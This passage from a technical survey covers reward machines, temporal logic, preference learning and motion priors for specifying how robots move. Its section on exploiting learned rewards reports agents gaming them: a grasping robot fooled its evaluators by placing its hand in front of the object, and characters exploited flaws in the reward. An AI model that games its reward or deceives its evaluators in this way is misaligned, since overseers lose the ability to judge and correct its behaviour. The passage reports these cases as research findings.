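Suppose an agent has to visit either room A or room B, and then room C. Its policies reach A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.95. It then reaches C with probability 0.9 from A, but only 0.05 from B, because the direct way is blocked. An agent that considered only the first subtask would choose B, even though the whole task succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 through A and only 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 through B.

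The order of training also matters, because a policy for getting from A to C must be trained from the positions in which the agent actually arrives at A. DiRL therefore trains the policy for each edge only when the search reaches that edge, starting from the states in which the earlier policies finish. The resulting plan succeeds with a probability at least as high as the product of the success probabilities of the edges along its path.

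In a simulated building with 16 rooms, Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with QRM, HRM and several other methods on five specifications of increasing length. The other methods all failed on the three longest. DiRL learned all five, and the number of training steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

DiRL also learned to control a simulated robot arm with the specification "near the block; holding the block; block lifted; block at the target". This rules out shoving the block to the target, since the arm has to hold and lift it on the way. The specification does not constrain the speed or force of any stage.

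These results depend on two simplifications. DiRL restarts training from states the agent has visited before, which is easy in a simulator and harder with a real robot. It also uses a single path through the graph, although the best next step might depend on where in a room the agent is.

### Quantifiers, stacks and counters

An ordinary reward machine needs a separate predicate for each object, which becomes unwieldy when a task concerns a whole group. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac et al., 2025) gives the example "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". Because the agent can visit the yellow checkpoints in any order, an ordinary machine needs a state for every combination of them that the agent might have visited so far. There are four combinations for two yellow checkpoints and 64 for six.

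Ardon and colleagues put first-order logic on the machine's transitions. First-order logic has the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), so the task needs only three transitions, whatever the number of checkpoints:

∀X yellow(X), then ∃X blue(X), then goal

An agent rarely stands on all yellow checkpoints at once, so the machine checks "for all" against a list of everything the agent has observed since it entered the current machine state. The ∀ condition is true when every yellow checkpoint is on the list, while the ∃ condition requires a blue checkpoint in the latest observation.

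The saving comes partly from moving information out of the machine and into the agent's state. To choose its next move, the agent needs a record of which yellow checkpoints it has already visited, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit to its state for each of them. Six checkpoints still produce 64 combinations, but the task description is simpler, which makes it easier for a person to read and for a program to infer.

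Their experiments tested the second benefit with a program that infers the machine from the agent's own runs. When the task was to visit any blue checkpoint, then all yellow ones, then checkpoint 7, then the goal, the program found the correct first-order machine, while a comparable program for ordinary machines ran out of time. The two methods performed about equally well on a task where both kinds of machine had the same number of states. A machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also worked with four and six, and reusing it along with the trained policies made learning considerably faster.

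Even with quantifiers, a reward machine also has only finitely many states, so it can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can describe. It can check whether an agent has touched the red block three times, using one state per touch, but not whether the agent has touched the blue block as many times as the red one when the number of touches has no limit.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a pile of symbols from which the machine can read and remove only the top one. In the paper's main example, an agent finds a treasure in a maze and has to return the way it came. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. If the agent went up, right and right, the stack holds right, right and up, from top to bottom, and the agent returns by reversing each move in that order,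 going left, left and down.

With four directions and up to ten moves, a policy that takes the whole pile into account must handle about 1.4 million possible piles. But the top symbol is enough to choose the next move in this task, so a policy needs to distinguish only five cases, including the empty pile. Agents given only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while agents given the whole pile learned it only in the 5 × 5 maze.

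Other extensions use numbers. Counting reward automata (2024) have counters that can increase without limit. With two or more counters they are as powerful as a general-purpose computer, but Varricchione and colleagues show that the agent's policy can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. They recommend choosing between counters and stacks case by case. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) allows a machine to store measured values. For instance, if the agent moves north by 3, the rule can require it to move south by 3 next.

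### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The machines described so far receive predicates that are either true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with the measurements behind them. Each STL predicate has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the measured state and f is any function that returns a number. For example, "The blocks are within 20 cm of each other" becomes 20 − d ≥ 0, where d is the distance between them in cm. Since f could also measure speed or contact force, some researchers hope to describe gaits this way.

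STL operators also have time limits. F[a,b] φ means that φ is true at some point between a and b time units from now, and G[a,b] φ means that φ is true throughout that period.

Every STL formula has a robustness, written ρ, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number is the margin. A few rules define it:

- For a predicate f(x) ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of f(x).
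- "Not φ" reverses the sign of φ's robustness.
- "φ and ψ" takes the minimum of the two values, and "φ or ψ" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the time period, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- For "φ until ψ", each moment in the period gets the minimum of ψ's value at that moment and all of φ's values before it. The robustness is the maximum of these numbers.

Taking the minimum for "and" makes sense because a conjunction is only as secure as its weakest part.

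Suppose a robot hand has to bring two blocks within 20 cm of each other at some point during steps 0 to 4, while always staying at least 5 cm from the table edge. With h as the hand's distance from the edge, the formula is

F[0,4](20 − d ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,4](h − 5 ≥ 0)

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between blocks, d (cm) | 50 | 38 | 26 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 − d | −30 | −18 | −6 | 5 | 3 |
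| Distance from edge, h (cm) | 20 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| h − 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The "eventually" part has a robustness of 5, the largest number in its row, and the "always" part has a robustness of 3, the smallest in its row. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, so ρ = 3. The run succeeds, and its tightest moment was at step 2, when the hand had 3 cm to spare. If the deadline for the blocks were step 2 instead of step 4, the "eventually" part would fall to −6 and the run would fail by 6 cm.

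*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) uses robustness as the reward. In two failed runs, the hand might stay well clear of the edge while the blocks get no closer than 40 cm in one run and 24 cm in the other. A sparse reward would be 0 for both. The robustness values would be −20 and −4, so the agent gets a higher reward for the second run even if it has never succeeded.

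Robustness is dense in that every run gets an informative score, but it depends on the whole trajectory, so Li and colleagues give it to the agent as a reward only once, at the end. This seems to have done little harm on short tasks. When they gave the agent hand-written rewards at every step, it learned only slightly better than when it received the same rewards as a single total.

One variant of signal temporal logic (STL) makes time limits optional, so that a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge doesn't have to set limits for opening the door, placing the bottle and closing the door. If one of those limits were too tight for the robot's motors, no policy could satisfy the formula, even though the robot could do the task.

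Li and colleagues compared robustness as a reward with two hand-written rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. One hand-written reward used fixed bonuses and penalties, and the other was a weighted sum of distances whose weights they tuned by search. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. When it had to visit three goals in order and avoid three obstacles, robustness was clearly better, and the fixed bonuses and penalties produced no useful policy.

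They then trained a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training on robustness again did better than training on a hand-tuned reward. In all these comparisons they scored the final policies by robustness, which favours the agents trained on it. However, a score above zero guarantees that the run met the specification.

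Computing a reward with minimum and maximum has two drawbacks. These operations compare quantities in different units, so Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's measurements to match the distances. The reward also depends on a single moment. In the example above, ρ is 3 because of where the hand was at step 2, and the other movements could have been much smoother or rougher without changing the reward.

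Robustness also doesn't give the agent a memory. In the 16-room experiments, the agent trained on robustness did badly, which Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute to its policy having no record of which rooms it had visited. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines robustness with a reward machine's memory.

### Which temporal goals can be learned

The main theoretical objection to temporal goals concerns guarantees. For discounted rewards, some algorithms are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and after a known number of steps the algorithm returns a policy that is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. That number depends on the size of the environment but not on its unknown transition probabilities, so the user knows when to stop training.

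Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. Neither "eventually reach the goal" nor "never touch the edge" is finitary, because a run that hasn't yet reached the goal or touched the edge might still do so later.

The argument uses two environments in which the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to the goal h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action can lead to the goal and which to the dead end.

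Repeating the right action forever reaches h with certainty, however small p is, while repeating the wrong one never reaches it. Until the agent first leaves g, it has no evidence about which action is right. The chance of leaving within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 63% if p is 0.001 and about 0.1% if p is 0.000001.

To keep the failure probability below δ, an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) steps. If δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 steps for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The number grows without limit as p shrinks, and p is unknown, so no amount of training is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues show that environments with a similar problem exist for every formula that isn't finitary. They also ran several published algorithms on such environments and found that the number of steps needed rose steeply as p fell.

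Discounted rewards avoid this problem because distant success adds little to the return. If p is tiny, even the right action takes so long to reach h that its discounted return is close to 0, so a wrong guess lowers the return very little. Under "eventually", success is worth the same however late it comes, so a wrong guess loses the full value no matter how small p is.

The simplest reply is to set a deadline. If the task is to touch red and then blue within 200 steps, without touching the edge in that time, the first 200 steps determine whether the agent succeeds, and the guarantee holds again. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that this is often enough in practice, and they give a reward that matches such a goal exactly: 1 at the deadline if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. Plain LTL is clumsy for deadlines, since "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100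 terms, but other notations express them directly. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022), for example, uses an "until" operator with a minimum and maximum number of steps.

Deadlines don't suit open-ended tasks such as patrolling a building. For these, Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Always g" means that g holds until the operator expires, and "eventually g" means that g holds at some point before then.

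Letting operators in linear temporal logic (LTL) expire at random removes the sudden jumps in the probability of success that make LTL goals hard to learn. Suppose the goal is to stay in a good state forever, and an agent slips out of it with probability 0.001 at each step. Under ordinary LTL, the agent's chance of success is 0, but it would be 1 if the agent never slipped. An agent can't tell these cases apart with certainty from any finite amount of experience. If the operator expires with probability 0.1 per step, the two chances become about 0.99 and 1, so confusing the cases does little harm.

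Discounting has a similar effect, but it can change which policy is best. In an example from the tutorial, one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it. The other leads to a state from which the agent reaches the goal with probability ε at each step, so it always succeeds eventually. The slow action is better if the specification is "eventually reach the goal". But if the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the fast action is worth 4.5 and the slow one about 0.74. The slow action is better only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.990 here, so a designer who doesn't know ε can't tell how high to set γ.

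Several methods translate LTL into rewards with adjustable settings of this kind, and the translations become exact only in the limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats these rewards as substitutes for the original goal. It also gives a general condition for goals to be learnable: roughly, a long enough opening stretch of a run must determine the run's score to any required accuracy. Goals with deadlines or discounting meet this condition, but a plain "eventually" doesn't. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a translation that uses average reward per step instead of discounting. This removes the preference for early success, but average reward over unlimited time has no general finite-sample guarantee either.

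A designer can also keep the original formula and assume more about the environment. If every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.001, the trap with a tiny p can't occur. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm for goals of the form "eventually reach g" that is certain, after enough training, to produce only optimal policies. But by Yang and colleagues' result, nobody can say in advance how much training is enough in an unknown environment.

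The choice between these replies affects how the agent acts as well as what can be guaranteed. An "eventually" that expires with probability 0.01 per step favours swatting the red block into place over pushing it carefully, just as discounting with γ = 0.99 did. If the reward is given only at a deadline that leaves time for either method, both receive the same reward.

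## The case for learning manner from examples or comparisons

A formula can favour a careful push over a swat only if someone has already worked out what makes a push careful. Researchers who regard manner as tacit knowledge prefer to collect people's judgements, or recordings of people moving well, and fit a reward to them.

### Recognizing a style without defining it

*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes tasks that depend on explicit knowledge, which people can state in words or symbols, from tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully state. Its example is a simulated humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control problems. The built-in reward is a carefully designed weighted sum of factors such as speed and control force. An agent that maximizes this reward runs at the specified speed but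 with an unnatural gait, even though the control force term already covers part of how the humanoid moves.

Physical robots have the same problem. Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) note in *Predictive Style Matching* that rewards for speed and balance rarely specify how the torso, arms and pelvis should move together. Humanoids trained on such rewards often develop stiff, asymmetric gaits.

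Designers can make simulated characters look more realistic by adding rules for symmetry, stability and low effort, according to *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021). But these rules may not suit every behaviour, and designers have to balance them carefully, sometimes again for each new task. A rule that is nearly right may still not be good enough. *Machine Learning for Data-Driven Movement Generation* (Alemi and Pasquier, 2019) reports that even people with no expertise in movement notice the smallest details that look unnatural.

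The argument is about what people can write down, which is less than a formula could express. An expert with good measurements might be able to define a gait that someone else can only recognize. Guan and colleagues also don't think that manner is entirely tacit. Their method builds on requests like "take smaller steps", which people can make even if they can't define a natural walk.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

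Preference learning asks people only to recognize what they want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it practical for deep reinforcement learning. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

- The agent acts, and a standard algorithm improves its policy using r̂, the current estimate of the reward.
- A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
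- Training adjusts r̂, which is a neural network, to fit all the comparisons so far.

The third process needs a link between rewards and choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If σ¹ and σ² are the clips, and o and a are the agent's observations and actions, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σ r̂(oₜ¹, aₜ¹)) / [exp(Σ r̂(oₜ¹, aₜ¹)) + exp(Σ r̂(oₜ², aₜ²))]

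Suppose the current r̂ adds up to 2 over a clip of a gentle push and to 1 over a clip of a swat. The predicted probability that the owner prefers the gentle push is then e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

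Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ (μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹]), summed over all comparisons

Here μ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the owner prefers the gentle push, the loss from this pair is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the owner prefers the swat, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training changes the network more, raising the reward for whatever the swat clip contains.

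People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. They also train several copies of r̂ and ask mainly about pairs on which the copies' predictions differ, although this made the results worse in some tasks. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. The network also learned more from clips than from single frames. This is unsurprising for manner, since a still picture of a robot arm beside a block doesn't show how fast the arm is moving.

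In the robot tasks, the learned reward still depends only on the current observation and action, as many hand-written rewards do. Training the network replaces choosing and weighting measurements by hand, but the network lacks the kind of memory a reward machine has.

### The backflip

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues trained it with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg.

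OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the code for a backflip reward that the team spent two hours writing by hand for comparison. The reward multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increases with height, joint effort and backward movement. The robot trained on it also does a backflip, but in the team's opinion a much less elegant one, so the hand-written reward missed some of the manner.

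This is a weak test of the two methods because it covers only one behaviour, and the researchers gave the feedback, wrote the competing reward and judged the elegance themselves. Other experiments in the paper give better evidence that non-experts can make the comparisons. On six of eight standard simulated robot tasks, the comparisons came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Across the eight tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. But these tasks already had written rewards, so the results provide little evidence about tacit knowledge.

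### Learning style from recorded motion

If recordings of the desired style exist, nobody needs to compare clips. Peng and colleagues give a simulated character two rewards at every step, one for what it does and one for how:

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

A designer writes r_task, for example to reward moving in a given direction at a given speed. The style reward comes from a discriminator D, a neural network that learns to tell recorded motion from the character's own. It looks at two consecutive states and outputs a score. Its inputs include the rotation and velocity of each joint and the positions of the hands and feet, but nothing about the task. Training pushes the score towards 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's motion by minimizing

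average of (D − 1)² over recorded motion + average of (D + 1)² over the character's motion

plus a penalty that keeps training stable. The style reward is then

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

A score of 1 gives a style reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 or lower gives 0. The character gets more reward when the discriminator can't distinguish its motion from the recordings. As the character improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. Peng and colleagues call the discriminator an adversarial motion prior (AMP). It is adversarial because the two networks compete, and it is a prior because it encodes what good motion looks like before anyone specifies a task.

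Both weights were 0.5 for all tasks. With about seven minutes of recorded walking, jogging and running, a humanoid learned to walk when the target speed was around 1 metre per second, jog at about 2.5 and run at about 4.5. No one had labelled the clips or told it when to change gait. One 18-second clip was enough to teach it to walk like a zombie. Another humanoid, trained on clips of walking and punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip contained both.

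When the task reward is sparse, adding a style reward can make it more rewarding never to finish the task. In the red-block example, the swat earned its reward of 1 at step 50 and the careful push at step 200. Suppose the run ends on success, γ is 0.99, and the style reward is 0.1 per step for swatting and 0.9 for careful movement. With both rewards weighted 0.5, the swat has a return of about 2.3 and the careful push about 39, so the combined reward favors the careful push. But an arm that moved carefully forever and never delivered the block would get 45.

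Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, multiply the rewards in their walking tasks instead:

r = r_task · (β + (1 − β) · r_style)

They add a further factor that discourages abrupt changes of action. Graceful movement without progress gets almost no reward. The constant β guarantees some reward for progress even when the robot's movements are still clumsy, so that the robot can learn at all. Multiplication works badly when the task reward is nearly always zero, as in tennis, where it comes only around the moment of contact. For tennis, they instead estimate the benefit of an action separately for each reward, put the estimates on a common scale, and add them.

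### Happy, sad and hesitant

The experiments so far don't compare learned measures of style with good hand-designed ones. Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, did this for a robot arm that had to carry, place and hand over objects in a happy, sad or hesitant way. The arm minimizes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

C(x) = C_style(x) + λ · C_task(x)

Here x is the planned path, C_task favours short, smooth paths, and λ sets its weight.

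For the hand-designed version, Zhou and Dragan studied recordings of an actress and noticed that she lowered her head and kept her arms close to her body when acting sad. They turned this into three measurements for the robot arm: the gripper's average distance from the base, its average height and how far it tilted from the vertical. For "hesitant" they added the speed at each stage of the path. C_style was a weighted sum of these measurements. In the other version, a neural network calculated C_style from the path instead of from these measurements.

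Both versions learned their weights from comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, with 16 labels each for happy and sad and 15 for hesitant. The hand-designed version's weights are easy to interpret. For "sad", they penalize distance from the base (0.97) and height (0.42) and reward pointing the gripper downwards (−0.50).

Zhou and Dragan then showed the movements to 60 people in one study and 30 in another. Both versions expressed the intended style significantly better than a neutral movement, with no significant difference between them. When people in the first study picked the movement that best showed a style, they more often chose the hand-designed version for happy and sad, and the neural network's version for hesitant.

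The evidence here is mixed. Three simple measurements matched or beat the network on happiness and sadness, even though both seem like tacit matters. Hesitation fits the tacit-knowledge argument better, since Zhou and Dragan struggled to design features for it. Their hand-designed version moved quickly at first and slowed down near the goal, while the network started slowly and sped up near the goal, and people preferred the network's movement. However, the speed measurements could also have described the network's pattern with different weights, so the failure may lie in how the system learned the weights from 15 labels rather than in what the measurements could express.

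Both versions are partly written and partly learned. An expert had to find the measurements by watching a performer, and comparisons then set their weights. The study also covered only three styles, and a network might do better with more than 16 labels.

### Motion priors in 2025 and 2026

Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every policy. They thought a prior could in principle be reused for other tasks, but warned that it might depend on the task it was trained on. Later results support the warning. Cheng and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal or follow steering commands, and measured how far the robots' motion was from recorded running. The table gives this distance relative to the typical distance between sets of recordings, so lower numbers mean more natural motion.

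| Source of the style reward | Reaching a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, trained with the policy | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| AMP, reused from the other task | 316 | 253 |
| Score-matching motion prior | 5.84 | 4.11 |
| FMP | 5.42 | 4.04 |

All these robots completed their tasks about equally well, which illustrates how little the task reward determines manner. AMP gave the most natural motion when it was trained alongside the policy. Reusing a discriminator from the other task was worse than using no style reward, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect the mistakes of one particular policy.

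The last two methods in the table learn from the recordings alone, before any policy exists. The score-matching prior, introduced in 2025, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise added to recorded motion. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the reward. The program adds noise to the character's own motion at three levels and measures the frozen network's average error in predicting that noise. The error is smaller when the motion resembles the recordings, so the reward is exp(−κ · average error), where κ controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

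FMP, short for flow-matching motion prior, uses a similar network to produce a corrected version of the robot's movement. It takes the last 0.2 seconds of motion, blends in some noise and then removes it. The result resembles the robot's own motion but is closer to the recordings, and the robot earns a reward for staying near it.

Cheng and colleagues can also give the network information about the task, such as where and when a tennis ball should be hit, so that a graceful swing at the wrong moment lowers the style reward. The robot struck 8% of balls with the task reward alone, 7% with a general motion prior and 81% with a prior that took the ball into account. Clean hits were rarer, at 3%, 6% and 59%. The task reward covers only the moments around contact, so the robot needed guidance on how to swing to hit most balls. The policy was trained on 500 strokes reconstructed from video. It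 also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

Other research has reduced the number of examples a user must supply. *Walk Like This* (Aurand, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) lets a user steer a humanoid with a joystick and choose its gait with a single clip. The paper defines content as the path of the body over the ground and style as everything else about the motion. In training, a network learns to reconstruct one stretch of a recording from that stretch's path and a different stretch of the same recording. Because the network already has the path, the other stretch is useful mainly for its style. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, then follows the motion the network generates.

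Style accuracy was 93.0% on ten styles that were not in the network's training data, against 96.3% on familiar ones, though the network did worse on finer details. The clip can come from an ordinary video of a person, so a robot's owner could specify a walk by being filmed walking, without defining anything or making comparisons.

### Labels and readable rewards

Guan and colleagues object that preference learning needs hundreds of labels per task, because a choice between two clips carries so little information. Zhou and Dragan used only 15 or 16 labels per style, which shows that some styles need far fewer, at least for a robot arm following short planned paths. In *LEMUR* (2026), two people each gave 200 answers about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes. One preferred fast movement, and agents trained on that person's answers took long, bounding strides. The other preferred calm,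 low-effort movement, and agents trained on those answers moved in a low crouch. Both people helped write the paper, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

Collecting comparisons costs little. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The larger burden is starting again for every new user and style. Motion priors avoid most of this burden because they need recordings but no comparisons.

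Guan and colleagues also object that nobody can read a learned reward. A designer who dislikes a gait can't find the term to change in the network, and it is unclear how to reuse the reward for someone with different tastes. Some newer methods partly address this objection. For example, because FMP produces an explicit corrected movement, a designer can inspect it and apply the style reward to only part of the body. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded only the legs, the legs stayed close to the recorded style, but the upper body's distance from it was 735, compared with 17 under a full-body reward.

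Nedelchev and colleagues use more readable targets. They train a network on recordings of human walking to predict 17 upper-body joint angles and eight named quantities, such as step length and step width. A humanoid then earns rewards for matching each prediction. Its upper-body style error was about an eighth that of a robot trained only on the task. The target values at each moment came from human examples, though a designer chose what to measure.

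Some systems mix learned and hand-written terms. *Olaf* (2025) describes a Disney robot that imitates an animated snowman. Its reward is based mainly on matching animation, with an extra term to reduce footstep noise. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a motion prior with five hand-written style terms, including arm swing and smoothness, whose weights a user can change while the robot is running. Readable terms like these don't guarantee precise control, because changing one weight can also affect the other styles. In the simplest version, raising one weight changed that style's score at a rate of 0.51 and each of the other scores at an average rate of 0.40.

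### What recordings leave out

A motion prior can only favour the kinds of movement in its data. When Peng and colleagues used only recordings of walking, the humanoid never learned to run and couldn't reach the higher target speeds. More data doesn't always solve the problem, since an agent may copy only a few of the behaviours available. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) trains separate walking and running policies for a humanoid robot, because training on both gaits together produced fast walking with long strides instead of natural running.

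Copying a recording too closely can also make a robot worse at recovering from a push, because recovery takes movements that no clip of normal walking contains. In tests by Nedelchev and colleagues, a robot trained to follow recorded clips had the most natural upper-body motion but fell in 21.5% of trials with pushes, about five times as often as the robot with predicted targets. The predicted targets depend on what the robot's legs are doing at that moment, which leaves it freer to recover.

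If no recording exists, an animator can sometimes create an example, as with Olaf. Comparisons still work when there is no example. Christiano and colleagues designed their method partly for behaviour that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as the movement of a robot whose body is very different from ours. Zhou and Dragan chose comparisons because sadness is hard to demonstrate with a robot arm.

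Recordings may also lack the relevant measurements. Motion capture records positions and movements but usually not forces. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *ADP* that existing motion priors make robots move in a natural style without directly controlling momentum or contact forces. They instead trained a discriminator on these quantities, using computer-generated reference motions. At the same success rate, their robot could withstand pushes about 17% stronger than one trained with AMP, and it recovered in roughly half the time. This gap is serious for the red block because two pushes that look alike on video can press on the block with different force.

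### Exploiting the learned reward

An agent maximizes whatever reward it receives, so it also exploits the errors in a learned reward. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in front of it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle, and the evaluators approved. In the game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This happened when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent had discovered such behaviour.

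Motion priors fail in similar ways. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a character meant to imitate a front flip learned to shuffle forwards, which kept it from falling. In another, the discriminator received no joint velocities, and a character meant to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

The usual reply is to keep correcting the reward. Christiano and colleagues collect comparisons throughout training, so people see new tricks as the agent finds them. OpenAI added lines to the video to make depth easier to judge, and Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator velocities. These corrections worked, but each required someone to notice the problem, and in the grasping example the people giving feedback had themselves been fooled.

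Wrongly learned preferences matter more when the robot is physical. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a user's preferences can affect how much force a humanoid applies, so learning them wrongly can make the robot dangerous as well as unpleasant to watch.

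## The case for writing manner down in terms of measured motion

A learned reward can capture a style that nobody has defined, but people can't read it, and agents exploit its errors. Some researchers therefore prefer to write manner down, using predicates that refer to measured speed, contact and timing as well as to objects. Predicates such as "the front left foot is on the ground" and "the body tilts by less than 10 degrees" describe how a robot is moving, and a program can check them as easily as it checks predicates about where things are, such as "near" and "on".

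Gaits are the best-developed example. A horse that goes from a walk to a trot changes which feet touch the ground together and in what order. A designer can therefore define a gait as a pattern of foot contacts over time, which reward machines and temporal logic can express.

### Gaits as sequences of foot contacts

DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, first applied reward machines to legged robots and trained a simulated robot in three gaits. DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, extended the method to six gaits and a real robot. The 2024 version has one predicate for each foot (FL, FR, BL and BR, for front left to back right), which is true when that foot is on the ground. A trot alternates between two poses:

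- Pose 1: FL ∧ BR ∧ ¬FR ∧ ¬BL
- Pose 2: FR ∧ BL ∧ ¬FL ∧ ¬BR

In each pose, the robot stands on one diagonal pair of feet while the other pair is in the air. The reward machine for a trot has two states, q₀ and q₁. It moves from q₀ to q₁ when pose 1 occurs, and back to q₀ when pose 2 occurs. Otherwise it stays in its current state.

Between two poses, all four feet may be on the ground, and the machine's state records which pair the robot has to lift next.

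The designer specifies another gait by changing the poses. A pace alternates between the left feet and the right feet, and a bound alternates between the front feet and the back feet. The other three gaits are a walk and two new to the literature, Three-One and Half-Bound. None of the six machines has more than five states.

The reward at an ordinary time step is R_walk, a sum of hand-written terms that reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed and penalize high torque, vertical bouncing and abrupt changes of action. When the robot reaches the next pose, the reward for that step is 1000 · R_walk. Because the bonus multiplies R_walk, a robot that steps in the right order at the wrong speed gets a smaller reward. The 2021 version had a similar safeguard. Its reward for a change of pose was 10,000 · tanh(Δx), where Δx is the distance moved forward in that step, so changing pose while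 moving backwards lowered the reward.

A bonus for every change of pose also encourages the robot to take very quick steps. DeFazio and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum number of time steps between changes. A robot that maximizes its reward changes pose as soon as it can, so the minimum determines its rhythm. The policy acts 50 times a second, so a minimum of 6 time steps gives a trot cycle of about 0.24 seconds, and a minimum of 12 gives 0.48 seconds. A user can change the minimum while the robot is moving.

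To test whether the machine's memory helped, the researchers trained three other agents without access to its state. One received only the usual sensor readings, another also received the current foot contacts, and a third received the contacts and the previous 12 time steps. In every gait, all three learned more slowly than the agent with the machine's state. The gap was largest for Half-Bound.

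Without further training, all six policies then worked on a real Unitree A1 robot on an outdoor concrete path. The robot produced the intended contact sequences and changed its rhythm on command. In simulation on flat ground, bounding used more than twice as much energy per metre as trotting.

Following a set gait can limit speed, however. In the 2021 experiments, the agent with the reward machine followed the specified gaits best overall but didn't cover the most ground, which DeFazio and Zhang call an unavoidable trade-off. The contact rules also don't specify stride length, body height or foot height, so two robots that trot correctly could look quite different.

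### Formulas for walking, trotting and bounding

A pose describes a single moment, but some features of a gait, such as the share of time a robot spends in the air, only make sense over a longer period. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues describe such features in signal temporal logic, which measures the margin by which a robot meets each condition. They trained a single policy for a simulated version of Google's four-legged Barkour robot, aiming for it to change gait as the commanded speed rises.

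They based the speeds at which the gait should change on the Froude number, which researchers use to compare four-legged animals of different sizes:

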